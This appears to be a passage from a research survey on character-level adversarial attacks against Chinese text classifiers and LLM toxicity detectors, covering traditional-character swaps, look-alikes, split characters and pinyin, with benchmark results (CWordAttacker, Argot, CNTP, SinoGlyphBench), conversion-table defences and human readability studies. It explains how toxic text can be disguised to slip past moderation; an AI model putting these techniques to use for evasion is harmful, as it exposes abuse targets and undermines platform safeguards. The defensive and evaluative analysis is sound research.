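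The embeddings of a character's traditional and simplified forms rarely match exactly, because Taiwanese and mainland texts cover different subjects and use different words, such as 軟體 and 软件 for "software". A simplified character that merges two traditional ones can't match both exactly. The embedding of 发 reflects the contexts of both 發 and 髮, so it will probably be closer to that of 發, which is more common.

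We can illustrate the effect with the invented review classifier from earlier sections, which averages the characters' scores and subtracts 0.5. The invented scores for 很顺手 ("very handy") are 0.2 for 很, 1.6 for 顺 and 0.1 for 手.

| Training | Score of 順 | Result for 很順手 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified text only | 0 | −0.40 | negative |
| Both scripts | 1.4 | 0.07 | positive |

The simplified review scores 0.13. Training on both scripts preserves the label in this case, but with a smaller margin.

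A model's coverage of traditional characters therefore depends on how developers prepare the training text. Su and Lee's picture-based model used traditional forms, so 乐 would be the unfamiliar character for it. Many developers of simplified word vectors first convert all their text to simplified characters, which leaves no vector for 樂. Google trained its Chinese BERT on both scripts. Large language models learn from web text, which also contains both scripts.

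### CWordAttacker

Xin Tong and colleagues published CWordAttacker, an attack that uses traditional characters, in 2020. Wang and colleagues describe it in their paper on ISSC only as a method that converts between simplified and traditional characters. Cao, Dawa and colleagues say in *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (2024) that it also replaces words with pinyin. They describe it as a black-box attack that, like Argot, deletes words to find the important ones.

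Two later studies used CWordAttacker as a rival to their own attacks. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Character-level Adversarial Samples Generation Approach for Chinese Text Classification*, ran it on 11 sentiment classifiers, from older statistical models to neural networks. They also ran an attack from 2019 that replaces words with sound-alikes. The table gives the average fall in accuracy across the 11 classifiers, in percentage points:

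| Reviews or posts | CWordAttacker | Sound-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Weibo | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Products | 8.7 | 10.3 |

CWordAttacker caused drops of 3 to 14 points. On average, it did about as much damage as sound-alikes.

Zhang and colleagues criticise both kinds of replacement for changing the text too much and producing poor examples. One of their measures of change is word mover's distance, which adds up how far the embeddings of one text would have to move to match those of the other. This measure is unfair to traditional characters. If a model has not learned that 樂 and 乐 are the same word, their embeddings will be far apart, and the swap will count as a large change even though the meaning is the same.

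In *Multimodal adversarial example generation method for Chinese text classification*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CWordAttacker on a Chinese BERT model. They also report the success rates of sound-alikes alone and of their own attack when it combined changes of sound, shape and meaning.

| Texts | CWordAttacker | Sound-alikes alone | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping reviews | 32.7% | 34.1% | 63.7% |
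| Hotel reviews | 36.2% | 41.0% | 65.8% |
| Spam messages | 17.5% | 13.0% | 34.6% |
| News | 27.2% | 17.4% | 44.2% |

CWordAttacker's success rates against RoBERTa were slightly lower, ranging from 16.0% to 32.7%. It altered 15% to 20% of the text in these tests, about as much as the combined attack, but succeeded roughly half as often.

Both studies report results for traditional characters and pinyin together, so they don't show the effect of traditional characters alone. The CNTP benchmark, which tested the two separately on large language models, suggests that pinyin may account for much of the effect. Writing the toxic words in full pinyin lowered the average detection rate by 7 percentage points with the Chinese prompt and 15 with the English one, while traditional characters did not lower it with either prompt. BERT may have reacted differently, but it was pretrained on both scripts,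 which should also have covered the common traditional forms.

### Traditional characters in CNTP

The table gives detection rates in percent for all nine models that Yang and colleagues tested.

| Model | Chinese prompt: unaltered | Traditional | English prompt: unaltered | Traditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 91.8 | 92.1 | 90.3 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 93.7 | 77.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.5 | 94.2 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
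| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 72.5 | 81.3 | 62.9 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 70.2 |
| GLM-4-Air | 89.5 | 93.1 | 91.9 | 92.5 |
| Qwen-turbo | 90.6 | 94.9 | 89.9 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.9 | 84.7 | 73.8 | 75.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 90.6 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 85.3 |
| Average | 86.2 | 89.7 | 80.8 | 80.8 |

With the Chinese prompt, detection rose for seven of the nine models. With the English prompt it rose for five, but no model's rate changed by more than 3 points. Each rate is based on about 2,500 sentences, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

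Some of the sentences probably did not change at all, because Yang and colleagues altered only the toxic words, and many words look the same in simplified and traditional script. One example is 精神病 ("mental illness"), which they use to illustrate splitting. They report that traditional conversion altered 27% of characters on average, the same share as splitting. Since most characters have no separate traditional form, that figure probably counts every character in the selected words, whether or not it changed. The characters that did change may therefore have had a larger effect, in either direction, than the table suggests.

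Yang and colleagues suggest that traditional characters can make models more sensitive to harmful content, but they don't test this. Models' familiarity with traditional characters from their wide training data is a good explanation for why detection did not fall. In one example, GPT-4o understood two words written in traditional characters and correctly flagged the sentence. But a model that simply reads 樂 as 乐 should detect the altered text at the same rate as the original, so familiarity can't explain why GPT-4o's rate rose by 12 points. The removal of hard-to-read sentences can't explain the rise either. They removed only about 177 altered sentences across all eight alterations. Even if all of these had been traditional versions of sentences that GPT-4o missed, its rate would have risen only to 87.4%.

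GPT-4o's results with the Chinese prompt fit better with the model treating mixed script as a warning sign. Its detection rate also rose, to 88.6%, when the toxic words were in full pinyin. Pinyin is hardly easier to understand than characters, so GPT-4o may have treated the unusual spelling as a sign of bad intent. With the English prompt, its detection rate fell to 61.8% for pinyin and 74.5% for traditional characters, so any such effect must have depended on the prompt.

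The results for Qwen2.5-7B also changed with the prompt. Traditional characters lowered its detection rate by 6 points with the Chinese prompt and raised it by 2 with the English one. If the model had been unable to recognize the characters, its rate should have fallen with both prompts.

A direct test would put traditional characters into harmless sentences. The false alarm rate would rise if the model treats these characters as a sign of harmful text, and would stay the same if the model is simply familiar with them. CNTP did not alter its harmless sentences, and SinoGlyphBench altered harmless text but did not cover traditional characters.

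### Repair by conversion table

The simplest defence is to convert every text to one script before classifying it. For a classifier trained on simplified text, a table replaces 順 with 顺, and 很順手 again scores 0.13. The classifier needs no retraining, and the conversion takes almost no computing time.

Converting from traditional to simplified is mostly safe because several traditional characters merge into one. 發 and 髮 both become 发, and a classifier trained on simplified text has learned to handle the ambiguity. The exceptions need lists of whole words, since a table of single characters would turn 乾隆 into 干隆. Similarly, 著 stays the same in 著名 ("famous") but becomes 着 in 看著 ("looking at").

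A service whose classifier learned from traditional text would need to convert simplified characters to traditional ones. This is harder than the reverse because each 发 could stand for 發 or 髮. Converters such as the free program Open Chinese Convert use long lists of phrases to turn 头发 ("hair") into 頭髮 and 发现 ("discover") into 發現. But the characters of a phrase can also appear together by accident. In 他回头发现门开着 ("He turned round and found the door open"), 头 and 发 belong to different words, so a program that matched 头发 first would write 回頭髮現, which contains the word for "hair".

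Japanese forms need similar care. 芸 is the Japanese form of 藝 ("art"), whose simplified Chinese form is 艺. But in Chinese, 芸 is a separate character for a fragrant herb and is common in women's names. Converting every 芸 to 艺 would correct the rare cases where 芸 disguises 艺, but it would misspell many names. Character conversion also does not translate regional vocabulary. 軟體 ("software") becomes 软体, which mainland readers associate with molluscs.

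The same method can't repair look-alikes. A table that replaced every 未 with 末 would correct 周未 to 周末 ("weekend") but ruin 未来 ("future"). The right choice depends on the sentence, which is why Li and colleagues trained a translation model for TextShield. A table could turn 木又寸 back into 树, since that string rarely occurs in ordinary text, but the table could not safely turn 女子 ("woman") into 好. A traditional character in simplified text nearly always stands for the same word as its simplified form, so a program rarely has to guess when replacing it.

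### A script that millions use every day

CNTP starts from simplified posts, so it counts the swap to traditional characters as an alteration. But traditional characters are the usual script in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau, where more than 30 million people live. A classifier that learned to treat traditional characters as a disguise would flag these people's ordinary messages more often. Converting all text to one script first avoids this, because the classifier then receives the same input for a message written in either script.

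People also often mix scripts without trying to evade moderation. Chinese-language newspapers in Malaysia have long printed traditional headlines above simplified articles. Mainland shops often use traditional characters on their signs, and a mainland user may paste a sentence from a Taiwanese website into a simplified post. An operator can check whether a moderator penalises such writing by submitting the same harmless posts in simplified, traditional and mixed script and comparing the false alarm rates.

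## How readable the altered text stays

Only people can judge whether altered text keeps its meaning, and five studies of attacks and benchmarks asked them to do so. The number of judges ranged from two to 105, and the questions differed, so a high score in one study may mean much less than in another.

### How people read damaged characters

Chinese readers are used to assembling characters from their components. Many surnames sound alike, so people often name the parts of theirs when saying it aloud. 木子李 is "the Li made of 木 and 子", and 弓长张 is "the Zhang made of 弓 and 长". Each phrase ends with the finished character, so the listener doesn't have to guess it. But a reader of 木又寸 has to notice that the three characters belong together and then work out that they form 树 ("tree").

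Context makes this easier. In 也塘里的水很清, the sentence about the pond, hardly any character other than 池 ("pond") fits in front of 塘.

In 2012, Guoli Yan and colleagues tracked the eye movements of people reading sentences whose characters lacked 15%, 30% or 50% of their strokes. Characters missing 15% were as easy to read as complete ones. At 30% and 50%, it mattered which strokes were missing. Characters that kept their overall outline were easiest to read, those missing the strokes people write last were harder, and those missing the strokes people write first were hardest.

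These results suggest that look-alikes and split characters cause different problems. Replacing 末 with 未 changes the length of two strokes and leaves the outline almost intact. Splitting 树 keeps every stroke but destroys the outline. Turning 池 into 也 removes the first three of its six strokes, the kind of loss that readers found hardest, so a reader of the sentence about the pond has to rely on the intact words around it. The comparison is rough, because a character with missing strokes is usually just damaged, while 也 and 未 are real words that can mislead the reader.

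The attack papers rely mostly on assumptions about how people read. Zhang and colleagues argue that people who type by pronunciation often pick the wrong character, so readers are used to sound-alike errors. Liu and colleagues add that users of Wubi, an input method based on character shape, are used to look-alike errors. But they also say that most people type by pronunciation, which would give readers more practice with sound-alikes.

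Wang and colleagues support shuffling, one of the alterations in their MTTM study, with a well-known English passage that remains legible although most of its words have scrambled letters. The passage is weak evidence that shuffled Chinese stays readable, because shuffling Chinese moves whole characters and can produce another word, as when 上海 (Shanghai) becomes 海上 ("at sea").

### Argot's volunteers

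For the original Argot paper, Zhang and colleagues recruited 25 native speakers aged about 24. They showed them 50 randomly chosen altered texts, each beside its original, and asked whether the altered text was comprehensible, which label it should have, and how well it preserved the meaning on a scale from 0 to 5. The speakers found 84% of the altered texts comprehensible and gave 91% the same label as the original. The average score for preserving meaning was 4.6.

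The paper describes 84% and 91% as shares of the volunteers, but at least the 91% must be a share of individual answers, because 91% of 25 people is 22.75. If every volunteer judged all 50 texts, they gave 1,250 answers to each question and judged a text incomprehensible about 200 times.

Showing the original makes the test too easy. Someone who has just read 种树 ("plant trees") can see that 种木又寸 means the same, but can't tell whether they would have worked it out alone. The 84% figure is therefore probably higher than it would be for people who see only the altered text, as they would online.

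The label question adds little evidence of readability, because volunteers could label the original text instead. Even without the original, a reader who guesses between "positive" and "negative" is right half the time. If people understood 84% of the texts and guessed the rest, they would label 84% + 8% = 92% of reviews correctly, almost exactly the reported figure.

Argot changed the label of 97.7% of reviews on average. If only 84% of the altered reviews were comprehensible, as the reader study suggests, about 82% of the attacks met both conditions for adversarial text: they changed the label and left the review comprehensible.

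The study does not separate changes of shape from the other alterations. Most altered words in Argot's texts were sound-alikes, look-alikes or shuffled words. Few were split, so volunteers may have seen hardly any split characters. Zhang and colleagues also did not ask readers to compare the layouts that Argot splits with those it avoids splitting.

Liu and colleagues report the same figures for the same number of volunteers and texts in the journal version, so this is almost certainly the same study. It used texts that had fooled the older networks, in which Argot altered 9% to 14% of the characters in an average review. Argot altered 32% to 39% to fool BERT and similar models, and the study doesn't show how readable those texts are. At a low rate, the changes can be mild. In one of the journal version's examples, Argot replaced 年 ("year") with 碾 ("roller") in the date 2010年1月 ("January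 2010"), an error that readers will notice but that won't stop them from understanding the date.

### Judging one sentence at a time

In the MTTM study, Wang and colleagues generated 100 sentences with each of 11 alterations and mixed them with the originals. They showed two annotators one sentence at a time so that no original appeared beside its altered version. The annotators rated how far they agreed that each sentence was toxic, from 1 to 5, and gave an average of 4.51. They also rated how realistic the alteration was, meaning whether a real user might write it, and gave an average of 4.12. Agreement between the annotators was high, with a kappa of 0.81.

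Because the originals were mixed in with the altered sentences, an annotator might have read a sentence in its plain form before seeing the altered one. The larger weakness is that judging toxicity only indirectly tests whether someone can read the text. Someone who understands only half of an insult may still recognise it as one, much as GPT-4o-mini later flagged sentences whose split characters it had misread.

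Only three of the 11 alterations depend mainly on shape: look-alikes, splitting and combination. Combination reverses splitting by merging two neighbouring characters into one, so that 女子 ("woman") becomes 好 ("good"). The reader has to take a normal character apart, though nothing in it suggests doing so. Because the averages cover all 11 alterations and both English and Chinese, they could easily hide a poor result for combination or splitting.

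### What 105 readers made of look-alikes

Xue and colleagues' 2024 look-alike attack on translators aims for changes that readers don't notice. They recruited 105 people on a crowdsourcing platform and gave them texts that had successfully damaged a translation, apparently 20 each from their own attack and five rivals. They told participants that the texts contained changes and asked whether these affected their understanding. When participants said they didn't, the researchers showed them the original and asked whether the meaning was the same.

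Participants passed an average of about nine out of 20 texts altered by the look-alike attack, and judged that eight or nine of those also kept the original meaning. DRTT, a rival attack that replaces words with others that fit the sentence, did slightly better on the first question, with 9.76 texts, but only 5.49 of those kept the meaning. The other four attacks averaged 5.07 to 6.66 texts on the first question and 3.88 to 5.77 on the second.

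Xue and colleagues conclude that their method disturbs reading least, and the ranking supports them. But if each attack did contribute 20 texts, participants thought the look-alikes affected their understanding in more than half of the 20 look-alike texts. The attack succeeded on 38.2% of the news sentences against the standard translator. If the 20 texts were typical, only about 16% or 17% of the news sentences would have been badly translated without the changes affecting readers' understanding.

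Participants found nearly half of DRTT's texts easy to understand, but in many cases they took the meaning to be different from that of the original. A reader without the original would have had no reason to suspect this.

The study can't show whether people overlook look-alikes, because the participants knew that the texts contained changes. People looking for a wrong character spot 周未 much more easily than people reading normally, who expect 周末 ("weekend"). Some participants may also have answered that a change affected their understanding only because they had found it.

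### Ratings for each alteration

Yang and colleagues had four native speakers, two with degrees in literature and two in engineering, rate the altered sentences in CNTP from 1 ("completely unreadable") to 5 ("fully readable and coherent"). Of the five studies, only theirs has ratings that compare all three visual alterations with the other alterations.

| Alteration of the toxic words | Average rating |
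|---|---|
| Traditional characters | 4.5 |
| Full pinyin | 4.4 |
| Sound-alikes | 4.2 |
| Emoji | 3.9 |
| Shuffling | 3.8 |
| Look-alikes | 3.7 |
| Splitting | 3.5 |
| Pinyin initials | 3.5 |

Pinyin initials replace each character with the first letter of its pronunciation, so 生日 ("birthday", *shengri*) becomes *sr*. Many other words have the same initials, so the reader has to guess from context. Split characters received the same rating as pinyin initials, although they usually still contain everything needed to identify the original character, so the raters seem to have penalised reading effort as well as lost information.

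Look-alikes scored half a point lower than sound-alikes, possibly because readers have more practice with typing errors based on pronunciation. CNTP's look-alikes were also often crude, with many made by adding or removing a component. The models were least accurate on sound-alikes, which were among the easiest alterations for people to read. So human readability and model accuracy can differ more for changes of sound than for changes of shape.

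Traditional characters got the highest rating, 4.5, but not a perfect one. The raters may have found some of them unfamiliar, or may have disliked seeing two scripts in one sentence. Online posts can also be hard to follow before anyone alters them, and some of the sentences probably didn't change at all. Yang and colleagues report no ratings for the original sentences, which may also have scored close to 4.5.

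Yang and colleagues discarded sentences rated below 3, but this can have inflated the averages only slightly, because they discarded at most 177 sentences (0.9%). Even if all 177 were sentences with split characters and had a rating of 1, including them would lower the average for splitting only from 3.5 to about 3.3. The cutoff was lenient, however, since 3 is the middle of the scale.

A more serious problem is that the raters may have already known what the sentences said. The same team of four also checked whether GPT-4o-mini had selected the right toxic words in the originals. A person who did both jobs for a sentence, or rated several of its eight versions, would have found the split version easier to read than someone new to the sentence. The raters also only rated how understandable a sentence was, and nobody checked whether they had understood it correctly.

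### Recovering a character without context

For SinoGlyphBench, Wang and colleagues showed two undergraduates 572 altered forms without context, such as カロ or 力口 for 加 ("add"), and asked which character each stood for. Of the 1,144 answers, 99.13% were correct (100% for cross-script forms and 99.08% for split ones). Every form had at least one correct answer.

The percentages also imply how many forms of each kind there were. An accuracy of 99.13% on 1,144 answers means ten errors, all on split forms. Ten errors give the 99.08% accuracy on split forms only if there were between 541 and 546 split forms, which leaves 26 to 31 cross-script ones. The perfect score for cross-script forms is therefore based on about 56 answers. If people misread one such form in 20, they would still get 56 answers in a row right about 6% of the time. This is thin evidence that people can read cross-script forms,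 given that half of the benchmark's comparisons between original and altered texts use cross-script substitution.

The researchers had also chosen the forms by hand and kept only those from which they could recover the original character. This makes sense for a benchmark, since a model's failure is more informative if people can read the text. But it means the 99% confirms the researchers' selection and is little evidence of how readable the characters that internet users split are. The paper gives an example of a form that would not qualify. In the idiom 小肚鸡肠 ("narrow-minded"), 肚 splits into 月 and 土, and 鸡 into 又 and 鸟. The right side of 肠 is not an ordinary character, so a program has to imitate it with other symbols. Wang and colleagues say that readers have difficulty identifying the result, 小月土又鸟月弓〕.

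The test was harder than normal reading because the annotators had no context, but easier because each form was separate and they knew that it stood for one character. In 亻尔口昌哥欠 ("you sing"), nothing marks where one character ends and the next begins. The reader has to pair 口 with 昌 to get 唱 ("sing") and 哥 with 欠 to get 歌 ("song"), although 哥 alone means "elder brother". Some splits also form ordinary words. 女子 can be a split 好, but a reader will take it as "woman" unless the sentence makes that impossible.

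The annotators did much better than the language models of 2023 and 2024, the best of which named about 40% of characters correctly from their components and layout. The models' test included many more unusual characters, which partly explains the gap.

In a separate preference study, two annotators compared 200 pairs, each with a split and a cross-script version of the same text. They could choose either version, a tie or neither. Wang and colleagues counted a pair for one version if at least one annotator chose it and no one chose the other. Cross-script substitution won 148 pairs and splitting won 20, with 32 undecided. Cross-script substitution therefore won 74% of all pairs, or 88.1%, the figure in the paper, if the undecided pairs are left out. Some of the 148 wins came from a single annotator's vote, and the two annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.414) on whether the cross-script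 version was better.

Wang and colleagues report that the annotators preferred cross-script forms but don't say why. The annotators may have found these forms easier to read, closer in appearance to the original, or more like what people write online. Readability is a plausible reason because 力口 consists of two Chinese words, "strength" and "mouth", whose meanings distract from 加. The katakana カロ have no meaning in Chinese, so a reader sees only their shapes. If so, the form that people find easier to read is the one that models handled worse as text input.

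### Recoverable or unnoticed

Researchers disagree about how readable altered text must be. SinoGlyphBench requires only that readers can recover the message from what they see, even if the text looks strange. The ratings in CNTP and the comprehensibility question in Argot also allow for some effort by the reader. The 2024 attacks set a stricter standard. Xue and colleagues want readers not to notice the change, and Wang and colleagues, whose attack chooses replacements by sound-shape code, say that a native speaker should not perceive a replacement with a similar code.

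Their main example is the pair 骛 ("gallop") and 鹜 ("duck"), which people often confuse in the idiom 好高骛远 ("to aim too high"). This makes it a favourable example and a poor guide to the thousands of pairs that people don't often confuse. Their paper contrasts this pair with Argot's replacements for 骛, such as 凳 ("stool") and 物 ("thing"), each of which resembles the original in only one way.

Splitting a character can leave the text understandable, but readers can see that something like 木又寸 for 树 ("tree") is odd. A change that goes unnoticed may still alter the meaning. A reader of 周未 may see the expected word, 周末 ("weekend"), and understand the sentence as intended. But a reader of 他卖了一辆车 ("he sold a car") sees 卖 ("sell") correctly and has no reason to think that the writer wrote 买 ("buy"). Swapping 末 and 未 can also change the meaning unnoticed, because 未了 ("unfinished") and 末了 ("in the end")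 are both words.

| Original | Altered | Does the change stand out? | What a reader probably understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 种树 ("plant trees") | 种木又寸 | Yes | "Plant trees", after a moment |
| 种树 | 种樹 | Yes, as another script | "Plant trees" |
| 周末 ("weekend") | 周未 | Often not | "Weekend" |
| 他买了一辆车 ("he bought a car") | 他卖了一辆车 | No | "He sold a car" |

The last row is not adversarial text under the usual definition, although it would score very well on a program that compares images. Translating the altered sentence as "he sold a car" is correct, but an automatic score would still penalise that translation for differing from the reference. To catch such cases, researchers have to ask people what the altered sentence means before showing them the original, because asking whether anything looks odd will miss them.

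The right standard for judging altered text depends on who writes it and who reads it. Spammers and people sending abuse to a particular person want their readers to understand them, and an obvious disguise does them little harm as long as it gets past the filter. Someone who secretly alters another person's document before it goes to a translation program needs the author and any proofreader to miss the change, so look-alikes suit that purpose but split characters don't. A company testing its filter on what users are likely to write needs realistic text, which is the quality MTTM's annotators rated.

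### Which characters and rates the readers saw

| Study | Readers | Share of characters altered | Changes of shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (Argot) | 25 | 9% to 14% on average in reviews | Look-alikes and a few splits, mixed with other changes |
| Wang and colleagues (MTTM) | 2 | Only words from a list of the 20 most typical for each collection | Look-alikes, splits and combinations, in two languages |
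| Xue and colleagues | 105 | At most 20%, one character per word | Look-alikes only |
| Yang and colleagues (CNTP) | 4 | 27% to 29% on average | Look-alikes, splits and traditional characters, rated separately |
| Wang and colleagues (SinoGlyphBench, recovery test) | 2 | Single characters without text | Hand-picked splits and about 30 cross-script forms |

Two texts with the same rate of altered characters can differ in how hard they are to read. Xue and colleagues spread their changes out, so a reader who has trouble with one character of a two-character word still has the other. Yang and colleagues altered whole words. For example, splitting both characters of 唱歌 ("sing") gives 口昌哥欠, while splitting only the first gives 口昌歌, which keeps 歌 as a clue.

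Splitting lengthens a text, so CNTP's rate of 27% also understates how much of it looks altered. If 27 of 100 characters are each split in two, the reader sees 127 characters, and 54 of them (43%) are pieces of split characters.

No study in the table reports readability ratings for text altered at the average rates of 32% to 39% that Argot needed to fool pretrained models. Some texts in CNTP must be altered at more than its average rate, but CNTP does not break down its ratings by rate.

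Most of the evidence on splitting comes from left-right characters. Argot splits only these and partly enclosed characters. The SinoGlyphBench splits that Wang and colleagues print, such as those of 加, 肚 and 鸡, are also left-right. MTTM allows top-bottom splits such as 亡心 for 忘 ("forget"), and CNTP may contain some too, but neither has separate ratings for them. It is therefore unknown how much harder a split character is to read when the reader has to restack its pieces.

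In four of the five studies, the readers were students, graduates or people in their twenties, who are likely to know internet slang. Xue and colleagues do not give the age or education of their 105 participants. Older people and learners of Chinese may find split characters much harder to read. The rating of 4.5 for traditional characters applies to a few words in a simplified sentence. It doesn't measure how well readers from Taipei or Hong Kong understand simplified forms in a traditional text, or split characters whose components differ between the scripts. For example, 树 splits into 木, 又 and 寸, but the traditional 樹 has 壴 in place of 又, so a reader who knows only traditional characters would need to learn the simplified form to understand 木又寸.
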